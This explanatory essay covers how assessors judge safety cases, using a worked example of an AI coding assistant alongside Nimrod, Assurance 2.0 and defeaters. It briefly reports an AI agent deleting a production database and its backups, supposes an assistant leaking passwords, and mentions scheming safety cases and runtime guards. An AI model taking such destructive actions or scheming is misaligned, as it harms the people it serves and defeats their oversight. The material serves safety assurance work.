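# How assessors should judge a safety case before deployment

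## What is a safety case, and who judges it?

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that a particular system will be safe enough when people use it for a stated purpose. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write safety cases to show that they have identified and controlled the dangers in what they run. Since 2025, some companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have published arguments of the same kind about their models. Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which covers security and other properties as well as safety.

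*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the British defence ministry's definition, under which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. Test results alone do not meet that standard, because they come without an argument for why they are enough. Neither does a certificate that the developer followed an approved procedure. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the conclusion must be about the outcome, namely that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

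### A small case, part by part

Suppose a software company has built an AI coding assistant, a program that writes and edits code and runs commands on the company's computers. The company wants to give it to its own 200 programmers. Before that happens, the team that built the assistant writes a safety case with these parts:

| Part | Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| C, the top claim | The assistant is acceptably safe for the company's 200 programmers to use on its code and live systems. | H1, H2 and W together |
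| H1, a subclaim | The risk that the assistant destroys live customer data is acceptably low. | E1: a trial of 5,000 tasks on a copy of the company's systems, in which the assistant destroyed no data |
| H2, a subclaim | The risk that the assistant puts exploitable security flaws into the company's products is acceptably low. | E2: a review by security engineers of 300 code changes by the assistant, in which they found no exploitable flaw |
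| W, the side-claim | H1 and H2 cover all the hazards that the assistant poses in this use, singly and in combination. | E3: the record of a hazard analysis, in which staff worked through what could go wrong |

The top claim is the statement that the whole case has to establish. Subclaims are the smaller statements into which the developer splits it, here one for each hazard. The evidence at the bottom consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the reasoning that connects these parts. In the example, its main step is that if H1, H2 and W are all true, then C must be true.

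W is easy to overlook. Suppose the assistant can also copy passwords into messages that it sends to an outside service. H1 and H2 could both be true and the company could still come to serious harm, so C does not follow from the subclaims without W. A side-claim works exactly like a subclaim in logic, but Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who devised the Assurance 2.0 method, keep it separate because it states the conditions that make the step from subclaims to claim valid. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that when a developer splits a claim by hazard, the side-claim has to be that the developer has identified every hazard. Evidence of a diligent hazard analysis by a well-accepted method might support it.

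H1 describes a real hazard. In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the firm's production database and its volume-level backups with a single call. Stroud (2026) quotes him in the talk *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*.

E1, the evidence for H1, directly shows only that the assistant destroyed no data in 5,000 trial tasks, whereas H1 is about future tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby call a statement of what the tests found a "measured claim" and the conclusion the developer wants to draw from it a "useful claim", and they expect a written reason for moving from the first to the second. Here the reason might be that the trial tasks resemble the programmers' daily work and that the copy behaves like the live systems.

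Even with that reason in place, clean tests prove less than most people expect. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. Similarly, 5,000 clean tasks give the company roughly even odds of getting through the next 5,000 without a failure, which is one day's work if each of the 200 programmers gives the assistant 25 tasks a day. To show by testing alone that a critical failure on an airliner occurs no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test for around 115,000 years.

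In aviation, engineers close the gap with knowledge of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if the way engineers designed and checked the software already makes them 95% confident that it contains no critical fault, then *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. The company in the example could look for similar knowledge, for instance by showing that the assistant's account has no permission to delete live data. Barriers outside the model matter especially for AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody yet understands in detail how a learned model works, and that testing it from outside gives very low confidence. They therefore recommend "guards", simpler components that check the AI's behaviour as it runs and that engineers can understand well enough to trust.

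A reviewer who thinks of the leaked passwords has found a defeater, which is a stated reason why a claim, a step or a piece of evidence in the case may not hold. A defeater counts as a doubt until someone investigates it.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965. Most British safety law at the time consisted of specific rules, which legislators added after accidents and which lagged behind new technology. Stroud recounts that the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set a goal and left employers to work out how to meet it. Employers then needed a way to show they had met the goal, and the safety case grew to fill that need.

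The explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988 and did more than any other accident to spread the use of safety cases. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. By the late 1990s, *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield) listed military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that required an explicit safety case. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in 2017, Britain introduced essentially the same duty for higher-risk residential buildings.

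In the 1970s engineers began to require an explicit argument that the design, checks and tests together made the system safe. In the 1990s, according to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they started to organise the argument as a tree of claims. Two ways of drawing these trees, Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation, date from then and are still in use. The coding-assistant example follows Claims-Arguments-Evidence.

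Safety cases entered the field of frontier AI in 2024, mainly through two papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and the other by Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases the same year. AI companies already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for measuring dangerous capabilities and responding to them. A safety case applies to one system, and Buhl and colleagues say it must show that the developer followed its framework and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

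Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that rests on inability, meaning that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and for some additional training, and must write a new case once improvements use up the margin. They do not claim that such a case would be good enough, even for near-term systems. For more dangerous models, they expect developers to argue that safeguards hold or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm.

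Google DeepMind published a full safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims that its developers do not share. DeepMind argues that a model needs both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research.

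The link to deployment is clearer at Anthropic. Its policy used to require an "affirmative case" about misalignment, the risk from a model pursuing the wrong goals, once a model crossed a threshold in its ability to do AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that it was getting hard to rule that out with confidence, and published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Later that month, the company rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports, which are published arguments about how much risk its models pose. In the first report, Anthropic aimed to assess the catastrophic risk from its systems, given their capabilities and the measures in place to reduce the risk.

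A Risk Report works much like a safety case but can reach a different kind of conclusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to producing a report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. The conclusion may therefore be that a risk is worth running, which is a different claim from C in the example and needs different support.

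Some safety engineers have criticized how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start too late, when the model is finished and the developer tests it and finds no problem. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. The objection applies to the coding assistant, because E1 and E2 both check a finished product and the case doesn't describe how the company trained the assistant or which dangers it tried to remove during training.

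### Who writes, who assesses and who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe a process with three parties. The developer writes the case, an assessor from inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, decides whether to deploy. In the example, these could be the team that built the assistant, an engineer who had no part in building it, and the chief executive.

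The developer has to make the system safe and give true and compelling reasons for believing that it is. The assessor has to establish whether the developer has done both, and accept or reject the case with confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that assessors review the case rather than reconstruct it. Assessors may also commission their own analyses, which can turn up new evidence and lead to changes in the case. The assessor of the coding assistant would not normally inspect the 300 code changes in E2 again, but would ask how the security engineers chose them and whether that kind of review would have caught the flaws that matter. If the answers are unsatisfying, the assessor can ask another team to examine a fresh sample.

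At the end of the review, the assessor may write a sentencing statement, which gives a verdict on the case and the reasons for it. Safety cases are often very long, so the people who deploy a system need a shorter explanation of why it is safe and under what conditions.

The decision-maker considers more than safety. A chief executive may reject an assistant with a sound safety case because it costs too much, or may be tempted to release one with a poor case because a competitor already has. Keeping the assessor's verdict separate from that decision lets people see afterwards whether a bad deployment came from a bad argument or from ignoring a good objection.

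In practice one body sometimes holds two of these roles, as when a regulator both reviews a case and grants the licence. At Anthropic, specialists draft each Risk Report, and the company then gathers criticism from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will deploy. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they have no vote under the policy. If the reason for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

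### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby first set out in their 2020 manifesto, is the fullest account of how to build and examine a safety case. Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, co-founded the safety consultancy Adelard and helped assess the software that would shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, has spent much of his career on mathematical methods for verifying software.

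They were reacting to ordinary safety cases, in which the subclaims in a step often strongly support the claim above them but don't guarantee it. In the manifesto, they ask developers to make the subclaims guarantee the claim where possible, and to admit the gap openly where they can't. They also limit developers to five kinds of step, and the coding assistant example illustrates most of them. Concretion gives a vague phrase an exact meaning, for example when the company defines "acceptably safe" in C. Decomposition splits C into H1 and H2. Evidence incorporation moves from E1 to the claim about what was measured in the trial, and substitution moves from that claim to H1. Calculation works out the value in a claim from other values, and the company would use it if it put a number on the risk.

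The assessor's judgement of a finished safety case must be indefeasible, a standard borrowed from the theory of knowledge. This means the assessor is confident that no credible new information would change the judgement. Some doubts may remain if the assessor knows about them and has consciously decided that they do not change the verdict.

The method developed around conventional systems such as flight controls and reactor protection, whose designers can explain what each part does. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby applied it to frontier AI, a field in which they describe themselves as outsiders. The reviewers of DeepMind's case used it in 2026.

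An assurance case should provide confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, take up the natural question of how much. They approach it from four perspectives, which their two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), sets side by side:

- Logical: whether the argument is complete and valid, and whether its premises are indefeasibly sound.
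- Probabilistic: how likely the top claim is to be true, a fairly weak measure that mainly helps developers match their effort to the risk.
- Dialectical: whether the case withstands people who are trying to find defeaters and evidence against it.
- Residual risks: how many doubts remain, and whether the risk from them is negligible.

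## Why is it not enough to check each step and sign off?

The traditional way to judge a safety case is to go through it part by part. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a procedure in which people check the evidence, the assumptions and the written justification for each step, and accept the top claim if all of these look good. For the coding assistant, the assessor would check the trial behind E1, the code review behind E2, the hazard analysis behind E3, and the reasoning from E1, E2 and E3 to C.

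An assessor who knew that H1, H2 and W were true would need no further reason to accept C. But an assessor can only find that a statement looks well supported, and a false statement in a safety case might look that way for several reasons.

### Why a bad case can look good

Developers write safety cases to persuade. The British defence ministry asks for a "compelling" case, and a developer who sets out to supply one starts with the conclusion and then looks for claims and evidence to support it. The assessor therefore reads a document whose contents were selected and arranged to support that conclusion. Diagrams can add to this effect. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, warned that an argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation can become self-fulfilling, because the goal at the top is to prove that the system is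 safe.

The people who write the safety case also have a stake in the answer. They built the coding assistant and want people to use it, and a serious flaw found late means redesign, delay or cancellation. Haddon-Cave cites a list of common traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is the "apologetic safety case", in which the developer admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explains why that is all right, which is cheaper than fixing it. A developer can do this in good faith.

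Readers then tend to show confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion one already holds and passing over evidence against it. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) treats this as the main way human judgement goes wrong in evaluating these cases. An assessor who reads H1 and then E1 will naturally ask whether the trial supports the claim, and 5,000 clean tasks do support it. Asking how the assistant might delete live data despite a clean trial takes a separate effort, and nothing on the page prompts the assessor to do so. The bias also affects the people who write safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of it.

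Finally, an assessor who checks only what is in the case cannot see what is missing from it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by Michael Holloway of NASA, in which a teenager called Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game and Jon's father asks for a case that Tim is a safe driver. The case is that Tim has met all the legal requirements, has not had an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. The father could verify all four points and still not know whether they are the most important ones or whether they are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want data on how safely young men drive.

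The same gap can occur in a technical case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an argument for an insulin pump. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and the argument has one claim for each. If the pump could also give patients an electric shock and nobody had logged that hazard, the argument would look just as complete.

### How every step can pass while the claim is false

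The developer of the coding assistant has at least stated openly, as W, that the case covers all the hazards. This gives the assessor something to check, but the check can still go wrong. Suppose nobody at the company has thought of the passwords that the assistant can leak to an outside service. An assessor who follows the traditional procedure might record these results:

| Step | What the assessor finds | Verdict | The truth |
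|---|---|---|---|
| From E1 to H1 | The trial tasks resemble the programmers' daily work, and the copy behaves like the live systems. | Pass | H1 is true. |
| From E2 to H2 | The security engineers were competent and chose the 300 code changes at random. | Pass | H2 is true. |
| From E3 to W | Experienced staff used a well-accepted method and recorded every hazard they found. | Pass | W is false, because the staff missed the leaked passwords. |
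| From H1, H2 and W to C | If all three are true, C must be true. | Pass | The step is valid, but C is false. |

Each of these checks is sensible, and the assessor has carried them all out competently. The mistake begins with W. The record of the hazard analysis would read the same whether or not the staff had overlooked something, so the assessor cannot tell from the record whether they did.

More evidence of the same kind would not help find the leak. The company could extend the trial to 50,000 tasks and review twice as many code changes, but as long as the testers look only for destroyed data and exploitable flaws, the assessor will learn more about H1 and H2 and nothing about W. To find the leak, someone has to ask how the assistant could harm the company even if H1 and H2 are true. An engineer who started by listing every outside service the assistant can reach would have a good chance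 of finding it.

An omission within a single step can also go unnoticed. For example, the live systems might contain an access key that lets its holder delete the backups, while the copy used in the trial does not. An assessor who compares the two only on the points listed in the case will find that they match. But the trial will not have tested the most damaging thing the assistant could do, and H1 may be false.

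### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, was flying over Helmand province in Afghanistan, having just refuelled in mid-air, when the crew received two warnings almost at once, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that a Harrier crew saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet, six minutes after the first warning. All 14 people on board died.

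*The Nimrod Review* (2009) reports the findings of Haddon-Cave's two-year inquiry for the defence secretary. Fuel had escaped, most likely by overflowing during the refuelling, and caught fire on a hot-air duct in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The danger was long-standing, as the manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a further section in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

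The safety case was the best chance to discover these flaws before they killed anyone. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the aerospace company that had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft carried out the last. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave calls the finished safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training has reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

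BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were outstanding. Haddon-Cave later said the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully. It later classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

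In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, took full responsibility for them and apologised.

QinetiQ should have caught all this. Haddon-Cave, quoted in The Independent when the review came out, said the company was meant to be the ministry's independent "conscience". QinetiQ never clarified what its role required. It sent someone to the critical handover meeting without an adequate briefing, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions at the meetings. It also failed to check that BAE Systems had classified the risks properly and included evidence of how to reduce them. QinetiQ then endorsed the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

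Haddon-Cave traces much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who held this belief treated the safety case as paperwork. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who knew the aircraft best, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

The story is strong evidence that people who expect a system to be safe will endorse an unfinished case. It is weaker evidence that carefully checking each step would fail, because nobody did that. An assessor who had read the reports would have found H73 still open. A careful reader might more easily have overlooked the missing fire suppression, which the safety case did not address.

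Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them in-house, give operators a major role, and rename them "risk cases" to remind people that they are about managing risk and that nobody should assume safety. He also criticised auditors for looking at the process and ignoring the substance. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, had already told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

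### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses the term only for an argument that a system is safe. Her main objection is that people who have to argue this will look for evidence that supports it and tend to ignore the rest. According to Hawkins, Leveson also objects that developers often write the case too late to influence the design, and often treat it as a document to be produced for its own sake. Hawkins thinks both habits make confirmation bias worse.

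Leveson's worry extends to the people who review the case. In a 2014 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae reported her view that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of whoever presents the evidence, when they should be acting as adversaries. She advises trying to show that the system is unsafe. For the coding assistant, an assessor trying to refute W would look for harms missing from the record of the hazard analysis, rather than read the record to confirm W.

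Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, replied to Rae by asking why, if the bias is so serious, the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace don't suffer from it too. In another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor wrote that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors approach the work the same way. If that is right, safety cases are no more prone to bias than the alternative, but assessors under either system could still be biased.

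Peter Wilkinson, who helped build the offshore safety-case regimes in Britain and Australia, accepts the point about bias. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he says this bias is why both countries put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator, which he thinks Leveson neglects. He also objects that she relies too heavily on Nimrod, which he regards as a seriously flawed version of the safety-case approach.

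Wilkinson and Leveson also disagree about the accident record. Leveson wrote that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that published North Sea data don't support her claim. But he grants that major accidents are too rare, and have too many other causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases.

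Other defenders want authors to challenge the case as they write it. Hawkins asks them to draft one level of the argument at a time and treat it as a proposal. For the insulin pump, the first level would be the three claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The authors look for reasons to doubt those claims or the step that connects them to the conclusion, and deal with whatever they find before drafting the next level in the same way. Independent reviewers examine the case once it is ready, and may do so at several points during its development. Hawkins argues that this requires no new notation, because the existing ones are good enough when people use them properly.

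Bloomfield and colleagues likewise consider vigorous, sceptical debate the best defence against confirmation bias. They want a record of the debate in the safety case, so that later assessors can see which doubts people raised and how they resolved them.

These replies answer a good part of the criticism. A developer can write a safety case early and include the evidence against it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that developers produce safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases deliver the benefits their supporters claim, and add that the same is true of most safety activities.

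The replies are less convincing about assessors. Wilkinson relies on a regulator who challenges the case, but Leveson complains that safety cases draw regulators away from challenging. The Nimrod had an independent adviser who was supposed to ask awkward questions but did not. Telling assessors to be sceptical is therefore not enough. They need a task they cannot complete simply by agreeing, such as writing down specific reasons the case might fail and investigating each one. Whether this reduces bias needs to be tested in experiments. The task cannot guarantee that the case is complete, since an assessor who searches hard for missing hazards may still not think of the leaked passwords.

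## What is a defeater, and what does raising one do to a case?

In Assurance 2.0, an assessor uses a defeater to record a doubt in the safety case, such as a suspicion that the hazard analysis missed something, and to work out how much of the case that doubt puts in question. Bloomfield and Rushby took the term from philosophy.

### Pollock's two kinds

Much everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can force people to give up a conclusion without giving up any of the premises. *Defeasible Reasoning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia overturns the conclusion, even though the earlier swans were still white. In a valid deduction, by contrast, anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise.

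A rebutting defeater, in Pollock's terms, is a reason to deny the conclusion. If Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, his report rebuts the belief that they all are, even though he could be mistaken. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. If Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's report is no longer a good reason to believe that some swans aren't white. But Simon hasn't given a reason to believe that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by luck.

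News that the coding assistant deleted a customer database last week would rebut H1, the claim that the risk of destroyed data is acceptably low. News that the live systems contain an access key that the trial copy lacked would instead undercut the step from E1 to H1. The assistant might still be harmless, but the clean trial would be a much weaker reason to think so.

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) adds undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence itself, such as incomplete logs of the 5,000 trial tasks. Assurance 2.0 is less strict about categories and lets a reviewer raise a defeater against any part of a case.

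Pollock also explains how a defeated belief can recover. Someone who hears Herbert should stop believing that all swans are white, but can reasonably believe it again after Simon discredits Herbert. For Pollock, a defeater needs an argument behind it, and normally one that nothing else defeats. The exception is a standoff, such as when one reliable person says that it is raining and another says that it is not. Each statement defeats the other, and the listener should believe neither. Assurance 2.0 does not require an argument behind a defeater, because a bare doubt is enough to delay a case.

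### From a doubt to an outcome

A doubt can be vague at first, such as "I think there's something missing here", an example from Bloomfield and colleagues. Whoever investigates it may find straight away that it is unwarranted. If not, they sharpen it into a specific claim and build an argument for or against that claim, with subclaims and evidence like those in the rest of the case.

If the investigation shows that the defeater is true, it is sustained, and the developer has to change the safety case and perhaps the system. A defeater shown to be false is refuted, and the original case stands. The developer can also leave a defeater in place as a residual doubt, after justifying that its risk is small enough.

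Developers can keep settled defeaters in the case as commentary, but not everyone wants assessors to read them. Shankar, a colleague of Bloomfield and Rushby, says an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", and some people think assessors should examine the finished argument independently of its developers. Clarissa/ASCE, the software for Assurance 2.0, can therefore show or hide the defeaters.

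Most defeaters are exploratory, and question some part of the case without necessarily contradicting it. An exact defeater states the precise opposite of the claim it targets. "The assistant is not acceptably safe for the company's 200 programmers to use on its code and live systems" would be an exact defeater of C. Exploratory defeaters sit alongside the main argument, but an exact defeater becomes a step in it, because the developer establishes the claim by refuting its opposite.

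### The rules, worked on the coding assistant

Assurance 2.0 gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the case does not currently establish the claim either way. The values start from the evidence and pass upward under these rules:

| Kind of claim | Value |
|---|---|
| A measured claim, which reports what the evidence directly shows | True if the evidence is in the case, otherwise unsupported |
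| A useful claim, which the developer draws from a measured claim | True if the evidence strongly favours it and false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, provided that the measured claim and any side-claim are true; otherwise unsupported |
| A claim above any other kind of step | True if all its subclaims and any side-claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim with an exploratory defeater aimed at it | Unchanged if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
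| A claim with an exact defeater aimed at it | The opposite of the defeater's value if that value is true or false, otherwise unsupported |

A defeater is a claim and gets its value in the same way as any other claim. If nobody has built an argument under it, it is unsupported. A defeater aimed at a step or a piece of evidence affects the claim directly above that step or evidence.

In the coding-assistant case, the evidence is in place and strongly favours H1, H2 and W, so all three are true, and so is C. An engineer then raises a defeater, D: "The assistant can copy passwords into messages that it sends to an outside service." She aims it at W, the side-claim that H1 and H2 cover all the hazards. D does not mention W or the hazard analysis, so a person has to judge that D, if true, is a problem for W. The software accepts that judgement.

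| Situation | D | W | H1 and H2 | C | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has raised D | – | True | True | True | Nothing that the rules require |
| The engineer has raised D, but nobody has investigated it | Unsupported | Unsupported | True | Unsupported | Investigate D |
| D is sustained | True | Unsupported | True | Unsupported | Change the case, and probably the assistant |
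| D is refuted | False | True | True | True | Keep D and its refutation as commentary |

Raising D makes W unsupported even though the record of the hazard analysis is still there, because an open defeater overrides any support for the claim. C depends on W, so C becomes unsupported too. H1 and H2 stay true, so the company does not have to repeat the trial or the code review.

Values never pass downward, so a case can look stronger than it is. If a reviewer challenged the company's definition of "acceptably safe", H1 and H2 would remain true, although they might now be the wrong things to prove. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but answer that no calculation can determine which parts of a case its authors should change, and that the rules are meant to direct people's attention.

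Suppose the engineer plants fake passwords in the copy of the company's systems, and the assistant sends one to the outside service. D is then sustained, because the test has shown it to be true. W and C remain unsupported, but the company now has a flaw to fix and not just a question to answer. It could install a filter that blocks outgoing passwords and add a subclaim H3 that the risk of leaked passwords is acceptably low, with tests of the filter as evidence. It would then have to revise W to state that H1, H2 and H3 cover all the hazards.

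Once the company has made these changes, D no longer threatens the case. The case's authors can mark D "addressed" and add a note on what was wrong and how it was fixed. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a note may confuse later readers, who see only the revised case. The authors can instead rewrite the argument under D so that it refutes D for the revised system. With either choice, someone could still challenge the new W over another missing hazard.

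Suppose instead that the company's network lets the assistant reach no outside service at all. A network engineer can use this to raise a second-level defeater (a defeater aimed at another defeater) against D. Bloomfield and colleagues write in general terms that a defeater like D is refuted if the second-level defeater is sustained, but under their stricter rules, an exploratory defeater, even a true one, only makes its target unsupported. D would therefore stay unsupported and still block W.

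The network engineer therefore needs an exact defeater: "The assistant cannot copy passwords into messages that it sends to an outside service." The evidence could be the network settings, together with a test in which the assistant tried and failed to connect to outside addresses. This makes the exact defeater true and D false. W gets back the value that it had without D, and C is true again. (Evidence that strongly contradicts D would also make D false.)

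Denying D helps the case only if evidence supports the denial. Without that evidence, the case would contain a claim, an objection, and a denial of the objection, but no new reason to believe any of them.

### Why a false subclaim leaves the claim above it unsupported

A claim can be true even if a subclaim supporting it is false. Suppose the company had supported H1 with the subclaim that the assistant's account has no permission to delete live data, which would make the risk of destroyed data low. The assessor then discovers that the account does have permission. H1 has lost its support, but it may still be true, for instance because a separate program stops every command that deletes data.

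Concluding that a claim is false because a subclaim or side-claim is false is a mistake logicians call "denying the antecedent". "If A, then B" and "not A" do not imply that B is false. A step in a safety case has the form "if the subclaims and the side-claim are true, then the claim is true", so the claim could still be true when one of them is false. The rules therefore treat the claim as unsupported rather than false.

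Even in the step from H2 to C, the software will mark C as unsupported rather than false, because it does not interpret the wording of claims. A person who understands H2 and C can soundly infer that C is false, since it is hard to see how the assistant could be acceptably safe if the risk of exploitable security flaws is unacceptably high. An assessor who wants the case to record that C is false has to aim an exact defeater at C and support it with the flaws that the security engineers found.

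The company should not deploy the assistant on the basis of C in either situation. The developer's next step depends on the value, because an unsupported claim may need only a better argument, while a false claim about the system's safety can become true only if the system or its use changes.

### Challenges in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation, the other common way of drawing a safety case, has a "dialectic extension" that serves much the same purpose. A reviewer draws an arrow, called a dialectic challenge, from the objection to the part of the case it disputes. The arrow can also point at another arrow, such as one connecting evidence to a claim. A large X marks a claim or a connection that the challenge has refuted.

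As Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, the extension has no third value for claims that are merely in question, and no fixed rules for working out which other claims an objection affects. According to the notation's standard, that is a matter for expert judgement, and people will more likely redraw the argument at that point. The standard also lets them decide whether the finished case should show the challenges.

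If the engineer raised D in this notation, an expert would have to notice that a problem with W is also a problem with C. That is easy with four claims. In a case with hundreds, the Assurance 2.0 rules would help prevent anyone from reading the top claim as established while an objection further down remains open. The expert still does better where the rules are crude, for example in seeing that a false H2 is fatal to C.

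### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers build the case around doubts. In eliminative argumentation, the developer tries to refute every reason the system might be unsafe. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute adapted it to assurance cases.

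Their example is a keypad for entering settings on a medical device. One claim in the case is that the keypad markings are unambiguous. An ordinary safety case might support this with two pieces of evidence, a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors, and stop there. Goodenough and colleagues ask what would make each piece of evidence worthless or insufficient, and arrive at six doubts:

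- The experts may have reviewed a design that is not the current one.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- The people who took part may not have been typical users.
- They may not have used the keypad under typical conditions.

In the example, the developer has eliminated the first four of the six doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6, read as "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability. They insist that it is not a fraction, and it has little or nothing to do with how likely the claim is to be true. They care most about the list of remaining doubts, here the unusual users and the unusual conditions, because it lets the developer decide whether either deserves more work.

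On this view, a successful test is useful only when someone can say which doubt it removes. The 5,000 clean tasks in E1 would reduce doubt about whether the assistant often deletes data during ordinary work, but not about whether it behaves differently when it finds an access key.

*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), from the software company BlackBerry QNX, describes asking the engineer who writes the case to record every doubt and argue that the system is unsafe. Confirmation bias then leads the engineer to look for faults. Bloomfield and colleagues cite other reports of successful use of this approach on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

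In Assurance 2.0, a developer can argue for the top claim by raising an exact defeater against it and then refuting that defeater. The steps under such a defeater usually join their subclaims with "or", whereas ordinary steps use "and". For C to be true, H1 and H2 must both hold, but the assistant is unsafe if it is likely to destroy data, introduce exploitable flaws, or do some other serious harm.

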